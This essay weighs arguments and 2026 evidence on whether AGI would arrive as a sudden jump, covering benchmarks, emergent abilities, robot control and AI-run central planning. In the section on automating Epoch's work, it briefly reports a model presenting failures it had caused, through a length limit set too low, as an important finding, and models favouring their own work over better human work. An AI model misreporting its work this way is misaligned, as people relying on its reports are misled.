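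Tomasik also responded to a version of the argument from Bostrom, who suggested that an AI might pass a threshold in reading ability and then absorb the whole internet. Tomasik, writing mostly in 2014, argued that before any AI could read like a ten-year-old, somebody would already have given the web to one that read like a six-year-old, because even a modest gain can win a market. This is roughly what happened with GPT-3, which developers trained on a large part of the web in 2020, when it could manage only basic arithmetic.

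Patching is a weaker objection to Byrnes. He agrees that partial versions of the new method would exist, but expects them to be toys that nobody would pay for while language models do the same things better.

### Architecture and details

Hanson worked as an AI researcher for nine years until the early 1990s. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, he recalls that he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices, and that getting many details right mattered more. His experience counts against the idea that intelligence has a simple core, since the choice of basic design should then matter enormously. He added that learning consists of hundreds of separate skills, and that a small team would struggle to pull far ahead in all of them. Tomasik makes a similar point about data, and notes that even the most important advances in machine learning have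 tended to cut error rates by perhaps half, not by several orders of magnitude.

Hanson's experience predates modern neural networks, and architecture has mattered since then. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, performs better with the same amount of computation than the older networks it replaced. But several newer designs have roughly matched the transformer without clearly beating it. This could be because most of the gains come from scale and data, as Hanson's view would suggest, or because all these designs share a limitation, as Byrnes would say.

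The brain gives mixed evidence too. In blind people, the part of the cortex that normally handles vision can process sound, which suggests that the cortex uses a general method. But Tomasik points out that the brain also has specialised structures for reward and fear, and that much of what people can do comes from culture, so a single human-level AGI probably wouldn't come up with general relativity on its own.

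### No single thing to arrive

Both arguments for a sudden arrival assume that a machine could lack general intelligence one month and have it the next. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. There are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so equally reasonable formulas can give the same machine very different overall scores. General intelligence is therefore a matter of degree along many dimensions, with no definite line to cross.

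Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, with surprising mistakes even in its best subjects. Following the philosopher Susan Schneider, they think it could become extremely capable without ever being humanlike overall. People who are waiting for a humanlike machine as their warning could miss the change. They also think a single result proves little about general ability. A machine may have broad ability despite making an absurd mistake, just as humans have it despite falling for optical illusions, and may lack it despite a high score on an IQ test.

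This is a good reason to think people will never agree on the day AGI arrived, but a much weaker reason to doubt that there will be a jump. Even if there were a thousand separate abilities and no correct way to average them, a discovery that greatly improved nine hundred of them in the same month would make every reasonable average jump. Whether there is a jump therefore depends largely on whether abilities improve together, which researchers have been able to study in language models.

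### What happened as language models grew

Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) compared the scores of many families of language models on eight standard tests. Three underlying factors explained the scores well, and the largest rose smoothly as training computation grew a hundred thousandfold. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that something like general competence grows smoothly with computation. The result also means that language models' abilities tend to rise together, at least on tests that people chose. A single score is therefore more informative than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument might suggest, though the choice of tests remains just as arbitrary.

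Shah and colleagues also cite attempts to predict models' results. Samir Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation used to train the model. David Owen found that scores on broad collections of tests were predictable when computation grew tenfold, with errors of up to 20 points. An error of that size could hide a substantial change in ability, but one far smaller than a leap from useless to expert.

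On this basis, and because large jumps are rare in the history of technology, Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity" in planning their safety work. They expect general ability to rise without large jumps as computation, data and research effort increase. They do not assume it will rise smoothly over time. If AI began doing most of the research, effort and ability could both increase so quickly that the change would look something like a jump. They can also tolerate surprises that are small, rare and narrow, because a machine with one unexpected new skill would usually still lack others it needs to do serious harm.

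They also explain why progress in a heavily funded field should be smooth. Researchers split a big problem into many smaller ones. If every piece is necessary, a breakthrough in one leaves another as the bottleneck. If the pieces can substitute for one another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and the lucky breaks and disappointments partly cancel out. This is a sensible account of normal progress, but it doesn't cover the case the missing-part argument describes, where every piece is necessary and only one is missing, so a breakthrough in that one leaves no bottleneck.

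### The dispute over emergent abilities

For a few years, the main evidence that language models could improve suddenly came from individual tasks. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which were absent in small models, appeared in large ones, and could not be predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. Performance stayed close to random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

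In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most of these cases came from the scoring rule. Many tests gave credit only for an answer that was exactly right. Suppose an answer has ten words, and a model's chance of getting each word right rises steadily as the model grows:

| Chance of getting each word right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
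| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If only perfect answers count, scores barely change as the accuracy on each word rises from 50% to 70%, and then they climb rapidly, whereas scores based on the number of correct words improve steadily throughout. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to scores that gave partial credit, many of the abrupt rises became smoother and easier to predict. Having too few measurements had also made curves look more abrupt, since even a smooth curve can look like a step when it is drawn from only five models spread over a huge range of sizes. Ruan and colleagues later predicted abilities from Wei's collection that had seemed unpredictable.

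Shah and colleagues searched this literature for models that had gone from guessing to more than 90% correct in a single increase in scale, and found only a few. GPT-3 did it on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 did it on a test designed to be hard for language models. In both cases, training computation had grown roughly tenfold or more. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points.

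But Schaeffer's argument is less reassuring than it first appears, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. People often care about the strict score. A computer program with one wrong line may not run, and a plan with one fatal error may fail. Researchers also tended to find the smoother measure only after they had seen the jump, so it might not have helped anyone predict it. The dispute showed that most of these jumps did not reflect a sudden change inside the model, but a model's effects on the world could still be sudden.

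Shah and colleagues find thresholds the most persuasive argument for a future jump. Perhaps many new things become possible at once when a machine's reasoning becomes coherent enough. A small precedent is "chain of thought", the technique of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. It doesn't help small models, but above a certain size it starts to beat answering directly. However, both methods improve with size, and the threshold is only the point where one overtakes the other. Average performance with chain of thought improves smoothly on both sides of it. Shah and colleagues conclude that thresholds probably won't matter much, since other technologies have them too and still rarely jump.

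A new method of getting more out of existing models could be more disruptive. Most studies of emergence vary the size of the model but not the surrounding software, so they would not detect such a gain. If someone outside the laboratory found an inexpensive way to greatly improve a widely used model, everyone with access to that model would have the new ability at once, before anyone had tested it for safety.

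All of this evidence comes from language models and their relatives, so we can't use it to predict how a different kind of AI would grow. Shah and colleagues say a sufficiently large change of approach would force them to rethink. They consider such a change unlikely in the near future, because the current approach has the money, the data centres and the trained workforce, and they know of no rival that comes close. Byrnes would reject the first reason, since the machine he has in mind would need none of those resources.

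Even if Byrnes is right that language models have a rival, its arrival need not cause a sudden jump. The best AI at any time would be whichever of the two kinds was ahead. If the rival was improving slowly when it overtook language models, progress in the best AI would speed up at that point but not leap. It would leap only if the rival was already improving very quickly. So the suddenness in Byrnes's story comes mostly from his guess that 30 person-years of work or less would be enough, and much less from the existence of a simple core.

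### The strongest models of 2026

Models have improved a great deal since Shah and colleagues wrote in April 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 162. In *The Epoch Brief* in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That is two points above Lee's score for the same model, so a difference of a point or two means little.

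Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November, which was above the trend for reasoning models before Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This is the best recent evidence for a jump in general ability, but the jump is small. Fable 5.2 led Fable 5.1 by eight points, while the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra had been four. At that pace Fable 5.2 was about two releases ahead, which in 2026 meant months. AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of earlier progress. A run of results like Fable 5.2's would mean that the trend had become steeper, which would be acceleration rather than sudden emergence.

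The single score also hides differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on a test of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues called it bad at software engineering in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026).

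In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) said that Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI, by which he meant an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He called it "jagged AGI" because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though no longer through simple errors or invented facts. This unevenness is much what Chilson and Schwitzgebel would lead us to expect. Whether AGI had arrived by November 2026 depended on small differences in how strictly it was defined, and nothing about the machine would settle which definition to use.

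### Could the models do Epoch's work?

Epoch also tested models on 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Full marks would mean Epoch could safely hand the task to a model. The best two of the six models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

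The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style, while a human designer made a simple one.

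In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two that led the index. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two scored about the same on the index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans.

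Byrnes could reasonably take that list as support for his argument. A machine that imitates well but does not really work things out would probably reuse existing ideas and fail to notice that an experiment has gone wrong. If he is right, later language models should keep failing the open-ended tasks however large they become. A different kind of machine should eventually pass them, and pass nearly all of them within a year or two of first attracting attention.

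If AI systems lack general ability because of one missing part, most of their failures would have a common cause, perhaps poor memory or a weak ability to check their own work. Scores would then stay below the standard on many tasks until developers fixed the problem, and those tasks would become feasible at about the same time.

If Tomasik is right, models will take over the tasks one by one, starting with the well-defined ones. Hong and colleagues have already seen this happen once. They removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Fable 5.2 scored higher than Fable 5.1 did in October, which also fits steady improvement better than a fixed ceiling if the two rounds are comparable. But Hong and colleagues warn that 65% of the marks need not mean 65% of the way to automation,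 since the models may have earned the easy marks first.

Even steady improvement could look abrupt to an employer. Work that scores 65% or 90% still needs a person to find and fix every mistake, though the fixes take less time at 90%. Epoch can stop checking only when nearly everything is right, so its standard resembles the strict scoring rule in the dispute over emergent abilities. If many tasks are close to that standard at the same time, a modest improvement in the models could bring a large share of them up to it in one release.

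## What would an AGI gain from narrow expert systems?

An AGI would not need to excel at everything itself if it could run narrow programs that already outperform people. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go in 2016, and in 2020 its AlphaFold 2 solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting protein structures, according to Hassabis and Manyika (2026) in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*. The integration argument for a jump is that the first AGI could use all such superhuman programs, because it could operate software at least as well as a skilled person. It would then be superhuman in all their fields on its first day, even if its own thinking were no better than an ordinary professional's.

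Narrow expert systems would give an AGI less of an advantage over people than they might seem to, because people can run the same programs. A biologist with AlphaFold can already predict protein structures far better than anyone could unaided, and DeepMind has put the program's predictions for about 200 million proteins in a free database. The AGI's advantage would therefore come from using these tools in ways that people could not.

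One advantage an AGI would gain from narrow expert systems is breadth. Most people master the tools of a single profession. A hundred specialised programs make 4,950 possible pairs, and for most of those pairs, probably nobody is expert in both programs. Most pairs would be useless (a chess engine is of little use in protein design, for example), but an AGI that knew every program could look for the useful ones. Another advantage is speed, which is easier to quantify.

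### Fifty design rounds

Suppose a company wants to design a better pump. In each round, a simulation program tests a design in one minute, and then somebody interprets the results and decides what to change. The work takes fifty rounds.

| Who interprets the results | Time to interpret, per round | Total for fifty rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 2 hours | About 101 hours |
| Earlier, weaker AI | 10 minutes | 550 minutes |
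| AGI | 1 minute | 100 minutes |

The AGI finishes about 60 times as fast as the human expert. But if the company already had the weaker AI, which is 11 times as fast as the expert, switching to the AGI makes the work only 5.5 times as fast. The size of the jump when AGI arrives therefore depends on what people were already using.

The table leaves out any time spent checking the weaker AI's work. If a human spent half an hour checking each interpretation, the work would take 2,050 minutes with the weaker AI, and the AGI would be about 20 times faster. The best reason to expect some jump here is that an AI people can leave alone can save much more time than one that is nearly reliable. Better judgement could matter even more than speed. An AGI that chose its changes well enough to finish in ten rounds would need only 20 minutes. But even if interpretation were instant, each round would still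 need a minute of simulation, and many real tests take days.

The uneven-skills argument, illustrated earlier by the self-driving car, also suggests large gains of this kind, because people can't borrow an AGI's ability to interpret a simulation's output within a minute. AI Impacts thinks this argument has been successfully countered, because machines have often replaced people or older machines without causing large jumps. It would reconsider if such jumps had been common but overlooked, which is possible because they could be mistaken for the first appearance of something new. It would also reconsider if a special feature of AGI made cooperation between people and machines a poor substitute. The ability to move between hundreds of tools without pausing might be such a feature.

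AI Impacts argues that easy copying can magnify an existing jump in capability but can't create one. For example, a company can install a new audio player on millions of machines at once, but on each machine it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Access to tools seems to work in much the same way, multiplying whatever lead the AGI has over the AI that used those tools before it.

### Reading everything

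Bostrom suggested that an AGI might also absorb written knowledge as soon as it was created. Tomasik expected weaker systems to do this first. He also doubted that reading the internet would produce a superintelligence capable of taking over the world, because humanity wrote the internet and so, as a whole, has already read most of it.

That doubt is less convincing because no one has read more than a tiny part of what has been written. Someone reading eight hours a day would need more than 200,000 years to read ten trillion words, a plausible amount of training text for a modern language model. If a paper on soil bacteria and another on pipeline corrosion together solve a problem, the solution may go unnoticed until somebody reads both.

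But language models have already done much of this reading, so it can't be a sudden gain for the first AGI. Most of the remaining text is unpublished, such as company records and laboratory notebooks. There are also huge collections of measurements, but Tomasik expects people to be mining those with other software long before an AGI arrives. A better reader could still get more out of the same text, but that gain would be abrupt only if comprehension improved abruptly, so using the reading argument to support sudden emergence is circular.

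### Better tools before AGI

Tomasik thinks AI will beat people in many narrow fields before it can beat them at everything, and that people will use those narrow systems themselves. An AI that is expert at military planning, for example, could help people respond to a hostile AGI. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine human-level AI arriving in today's world, which he compares to imagining a *Tyrannosaurus rex* in a human city. He also quotes a commenter who expected that ordinary programmers would already be using any software able to help a near-human AI write programs.

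In science, AI systems weaker than an AGI have already used narrow tools. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind describes FunSearch, the company's first attempt to discover new algorithms with a large language model. FunSearch paired the model with a search procedure and a program that scored its suggestions. Language models were weaker then, Kohli says, but the scoring program could pick out the "hallucinations" that turned out to be brilliant new ideas. A later system, AlphaEvolve, built on the same approach. In mathematics, proof checkers do a similar job to the scoring program by rejecting any proof with a gap.

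A tool that catches errors is especially helpful for a model that makes many of them. It lets developers get useful work out of an unreliable system years before a reliable one exists, which spreads the gains over a longer period.

*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces a similar history in robotics back to 2022. That year, before ChatGPT existed, Google researchers built SayCan, in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like fetching a rag. Other software then moved the robot. The next year, Google further trained a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The largest version could issue only one to three commands a second, too slow for many tasks.

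Tomasik's argument is limited, however, because people get the full speed of their tools only if they let the tools act without waiting for approval. His own example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices fell faster than anyone could understand and an automatic "circuit breaker" stopped the fall. It worked because people had decided in advance what it should do. A military planning program that had to wait for a committee's approval would be much less help against a machine that could act immediately.

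### What gets lost when skills are combined

Kruel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, accepted that expert systems outperform people in their narrow fields, but denied that this means anyone can combine them into one effective agent. He suggested that a system with a single ability can reach the best possible performance at it, whereas general intelligence may need noisiness and flexibility that would make each skill much less efficient. Kruel also asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. AlphaZero has since done that, but it only plays games, so it doesn't answer his objection about combining skills.

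The objection doesn't apply to an AGI that simply runs a chess engine, because the engine plays equally well whoever starts it. Kruel himself distinguished between a tool and an ability of the agent using it. But an agent can use a good tool badly, for example by giving it the wrong problem or overruling a correct answer.

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in *Claude plays robotics*, a set of tests for Anthropic. Language models tried to do kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, with a simulated robot arm. They completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks when they directed the arm themselves. The language models did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model, a specialist that turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. But the combination still did worse than the specialist alone.

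The loss has been shrinking. Older language models interfered so much that they destroyed most of the specialist's value, while the best recent ones recovered most of it. The recent models were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail and less likely to accept every proposal. The strongest language models also improved the results on tasks the specialist could not do alone.

Kruel was right that something is lost when abilities are combined, but how much depends on how good the supervisor is. This loss has shrunk from one generation of models to the next. If that continues, an AGI would lose very little when it used a specialist, but the model released just before it would not lose much either.

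The choice of tool matters too. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. When Astra directed the robot's movements from what it saw, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder of two object-selection tests, while a conventional control program succeeded in 30%. When Astra had to choose from preset motions, it succeeded only 25% of the time, even on the easier test. Preset motions are a narrow tool, and the general model did much better without them. An AGI might therefore leave many of today's expert systems unused.

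### General ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that general ability could come from a large collection of specialised services, which he called "comprehensive AI services", without one agent having to bring the tools together. Companies already work this way. A chemist and an accountant need very different knowledge, so they can train in parallel, and a manager can coordinate them without mastering either job. Drexler expected AI to specialise for the same reasons.

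Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points on a map, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers part of the map, like a tile. When someone requests a task, a coordinating service looks for the nearest tile. If no tile covers the task, another service develops one that does. The search need not be slow, since Drexler cites an algorithm that could find a hundred close matches among more than ten million entries in milliseconds.

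Drexler argues that these services could together do anything an AGI could do, because they would include planning, coordination and the development of new services. A single self-improving agent would then add little. In his model, progress could be very fast because AI research would also be automated, but an AGI would not suddenly acquire the world's expert systems. Those systems, connected and already in use, would themselves be the general intelligence.

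One part of this forecast now looks wrong. Drexler expected diminishing returns from trying to make one system cover the whole range of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what that would mean. Single language models now write software, answer legal questions and steer robots, and they outperform some specialist systems. On a list of robot systems published by NVIDIA, the best language-model agent succeeded in 86.0% of attempts, while the best vision-language-action model succeeded in 49.2%.

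His claim about the division of labour has held up better. In 2019 he described a translation system that sent each sentence fragment to a few of its thousands of small "expert" networks, and many large language models now have a similar design. General models still rely on narrow software for fast, repetitive work. When GPT-6 Astra controls a robot arm, it decides where the gripper should go and other software calculates the joint movements, as *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, explains. With this arrangement, Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

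Narrow controllers remain in use partly because they are fast. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 decisions a second, while a language model without extended reasoning makes one every few seconds. The general model is usually the slow part of a robotic system, unlike in the pump example, where the AGI was the fast part. Williams adds that Astra is far too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would probably need a small model of its own in case the connection failed.

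### Sudden gains in robot control

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* reported how well language models could control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

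Astra played every melody on a toy piano correctly, got every sum right on an abacus and fitted every part onto a cart on a conveyor. The models were much worse at housework. Together they got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. Every model walked the robot to its goal each time, but this doesn't show that they could balance it themselves. Ready-made walking software exists for such robots, and in July Berman and colleagues had found that no leading model could control a humanoid without a pretrained controller.

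These results show the unevenness that the uneven-skills argument predicts, but they also weaken its case for a surprise. By the time a robot can do all the housework, including the laundry, people will have long known that its software can play the piano perfectly. A household that wants a robot to do everything may still notice a sudden change, because it will buy one only when the robot can do the last important chore.

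Progress in robot control has been fast enough to look like a jump. The robot-evaluation firm Playground compares systems by their odds of outscoring a reference model from 2024. Its paper *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the leader's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026, then more than ninefold in the next three months. At the earlier rate, the ninefold gain would have taken about two and a half years, so robot control is a little over two years ahead of its trend, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. On precision tasks, the leader's odds rose 21-fold in those three months after a year without measurable progress.

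Playground suggests that AI companies may have been training their newest general models specifically to control robots. Among 21 language models, those that were better at coding were usually better at robot control too, which makes sense because they control robots by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did much better with robots than their coding scores predicted, and a measure of general intelligence did not explain the difference. Two other new models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, did about as well with robots as their coding scores predicted.

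If Playground is right, these general models gained much of their new skill through specialist training, and AI companies could have predicted the gain. If it is wrong, an improvement in some broader ability also raised the models' skill in a field nobody was targeting, which would be better evidence for a sudden leap. Public test results can't yet show which explanation is correct. The difference matters for AGI because specialist training takes separate effort in each field, while a broader improvement could raise skill in many fields at once.

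Real robots also remain slow and expensive when a general-purpose model controls them. On the hardest tasks in one real-robot test, the best language model finished one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in computation. Playground calculates that after another year at the recent pace, the model would finish nine in ten, at about three minutes and $12 each. That projection is based on only three months of progress, but even much slower improvement would change which jobs are worth giving to a robot.

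The closest thing so far to the sudden gain that the integration argument predicts came with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at NVIDIA, said that his team put Astra into its existing robot-control framework on release day and overnight raised its scores on every benchmark to about 99%. *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), from the Chinese newsletter 未尽研究, reports his account and a separate result in which tools brought a smaller gain. Astra succeeded in 66.3% of attempts when it controlled a robot directly and in 74.8% with Codex, OpenAI's coding software, so the tools removed about a quarter of its failures.

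Fan's team improved so quickly because it had already built the framework and needed only a better model to run it. Other laboratories, factories and offices have also been connecting their software to general models, so each new model has more tools ready to use. This preparation also helps competing models. By late October, only seven weeks after Astra's release, 未尽研究 rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 slightly above Astra.

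## Would one fast planner outpace a society of many?

A company that builds the best AI gains little lasting power if its rivals can connect an equally good one to the same tools within weeks. Some people therefore expect the jump to come more from organisation than from ability. They imagine many copies of one AI planning faster than any government or company and carrying out their plans without internal argument. Together, the copies might outpace everybody else even if each was no cleverer than a talented human.

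In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks what a company would be like if AIs did every job, including the chief executive's. He thinks people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be and too little to the advantages of being digital. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly described how such firms would work. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) recommended it as "important throughout".

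People claim that a single AI planner would think fast, be easy to copy, share goals and memory across its copies, and avoid bargaining between departments. An AI could have some of these advantages without the others, and they have different limits.

### Thinking faster

Patel imagines a version of Google run by an AI modelled on its chief executive, with perhaps $100 billion of computation a year for its thinking alone. That would buy millions of hours of strategic planning. The AI could simulate how a regulator would respond to a takeover bid, then compare a thousand alternatives in the five minutes before a decision.

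But a planner also has to find out whether its plan is working. Suppose a person needs 30 days to think through each step of a plan, and an AI that thinks 100 times as fast needs about seven hours. Both then have to wait for the result before planning the next step.

| Wait for each result | Rounds a year, person | Rounds a year, AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 | About 1,070 |
| 30 days | 6 | 12 |

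The AI completes almost 90 times as many rounds as the person when results take an hour, as they might in software testing, but only twice as many when they take 30 days. With a 30-day wait, even an infinitely fast thinker could not complete a thirteenth round in a year. These figures treat the waits as fixed, though people or machines might be able to shorten them.

The AI could also test many options at once. A design with ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 possible versions, and an AI with enough laboratories could try them all in a single 30-day round. Somebody would have to build the extra equipment, though, and some tests can't be run in parallel at all, such as holding the same election in a thousand versions. A society of many companies already does a lot of parallel testing. Thousands of restaurants try new menus in the same month, and each owner bears the cost of a bad one.

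Fast thinking also makes distance more of a problem. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, point out that landers on Mars have to act for themselves because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. For an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person, a ten-minute delay is equivalent to a person waiting almost 17 hours. The faster the copies think, the stronger the case for letting each decide for itself instead of waiting for instructions from the centre.

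### Cheap copies

A human company has to find, hire and train every skilled employee. Patel argues that once a company had an AI as good as its best engineer, it could run a thousand more copies for the price of the computation, or copy an entire team that worked well together. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who says the best companies have not copied themselves and taken over every market because they consist of people and so can't reproduce, as a company of AIs could.

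Running many copies of an AGI could make expertise far cheaper, but not necessarily abruptly. AI Impacts considers an argument that it would cause a jump. Searching for a workable AGI design probably takes much more computation than training one AGI, which takes much more than running one, so whoever finds the design should already have enough hardware to run a vast number of copies. The group replies that the copies would mostly replace slightly worse software, as copies of a new audio player would. The number of AGIs could therefore go from zero to a million overnight with little change in how much work AI does.

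This reply is weaker if the older software needs human supervisors. A company might have enough hardware for a million copies but only 1,000 employees, who can each supervise ten. It could then use only 10,000 copies. The first version that needed no supervision would let it use all million, even if that version was barely better at the work itself. This hundredfold jump would happen only if the need for supervision disappeared all at once. If each employee could supervise a hundred copies the next year and a thousand the year after, the company would be using its full million before any AI could work alone.

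### Agreement between copies

Employees often pursue their own interests instead of their employer's, which economists call the principal-agent problem. Patel expects copies of one AI to avoid it. Copies of the chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and handle every negotiation, all following the same strategy. The central AI would keep sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they learned. He expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", because the copies could exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting them into words.

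However, copies that agree can all be wrong together. If a hundred café managers have different ideas about what customers want, they can learn from the cafés that succeed. A hundred copies of one manager might all make the same mistake and have nothing to compare it with. A central AI could deliberately make its copies try different things, but that would recreate some of the variety that a market already has.

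Coordination may also be harder than Patel suggests. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research from 2025 in which teams of language models often failed to beat a single strong model, and sometimes did worse. Those were early systems and the problem may not last, but the results suggest that agents can hinder one another even when they share a task. Patel adds that copies might do better to keep communicating in discrete symbols, because compressing a message forces the sender to work out what matters.

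He also expects the principal-agent problem between shareholders and the AIs running the firm to get worse, because the AIs would know everything about the firm while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. Perfect agreement within the firm would be useful to shareholders only if the firm also shared their goals.

### Knowledge that nobody has collected

Economists debated central planning long before anyone could attempt it with a computer. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a socialist planning board could run an economy efficiently by setting prices. Lange suggested that the board do this by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything in surplus until supply and demand matched.

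Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the hard part of central planning was getting the necessary information. No single mind has all of it, because it exists in scattered and often contradictory pieces, such as which machine is standing idle, who has spare stock, or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Much of this is out of date within days. Statistics don't capture it either, because they lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may affect the right decision. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

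That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supplied it. Suppose tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. The price goes up, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to something else. They don't need to know why tin is scarce, and hardly any of them do. A price therefore compresses a huge amount of information into one number, much as Patel's copies might compress what they know into a short message.

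Lange returned to the subject in the 1960s. He said computers had made his trial-and-error procedure out of date, since they could solve the equations in less than a second, and he described the market as a kind of slow computer from before the electronic age. He accepted that some economies might be too complex for any machine, and that consumer markets already worked. But he thought computers were better than markets at planning long-term investment, because current prices reflect current conditions, which a large investment changes.

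Lange's reply deals with the calculation but leaves Hayek's problem mostly unsolved. A computer can't work out that a warehouse has spare screws if nobody has recorded them, however fast it is. The argument about AGI therefore depends less on the planner's speed than on whether AI can collect the knowledge that Hayek thought had to stay local.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI increasingly lets central planners use local knowledge. It can learn from recordings of skilled people at work, vehicle sensors and sales records. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customers loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now find such patterns in its sales data. AI can also consider far more information at once than a human manager can.

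Their mathematical model shows how these two changes work together. A headquarters and a number of local managers, *N*, each decide how much effort to invest, and the question is who should own the local assets, such as cafés. The model uses three other quantities:

- *λ* is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the assets.
- *α* is the share of that value, before any gain from coordination, that a manager could achieve alone.
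- *K* is the number of local businesses whose information headquarters can process.

If the managers' knowledge can't be transferred, local ownership always works better in the model, since an oven is no use to a headquarters that doesn't know what the neighbourhood eats. If the knowledge can be transferred, and the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to produce more whenever

*λ* > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + *α* × (*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1)).

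Suppose ten cafés each have a manager who could achieve 20% alone. If headquarters can process information from only five cafés, coordination must make effort about 2.5 times as valuable before central ownership is sure to do better. If it can process information from all ten, a factor of just over 1.24 is enough. So AI that helps headquarters process more information can favour central control even when the benefits of coordination stay the same.

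Retailing has already moved in this direction. In the 1980s a computer at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third. But this is evidence for larger companies, which still competed with one another and bought from suppliers at market prices.

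Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect transformative AI to bring much more centralisation, with several exceptions. People may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, and local decisions may work better in turbulent times. Laws may also require human judgement, or people may prefer it, as they might in a courtroom. They also argue that machines that make decisions create new situations for other machines, which seems especially important for the idea of a sudden leap. A planner with 2030s technology might easily model the economy of 2020, but it would have to plan for an economy full of other AIs, whose plans could change as quickly as its own.

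### A firm is not an economy

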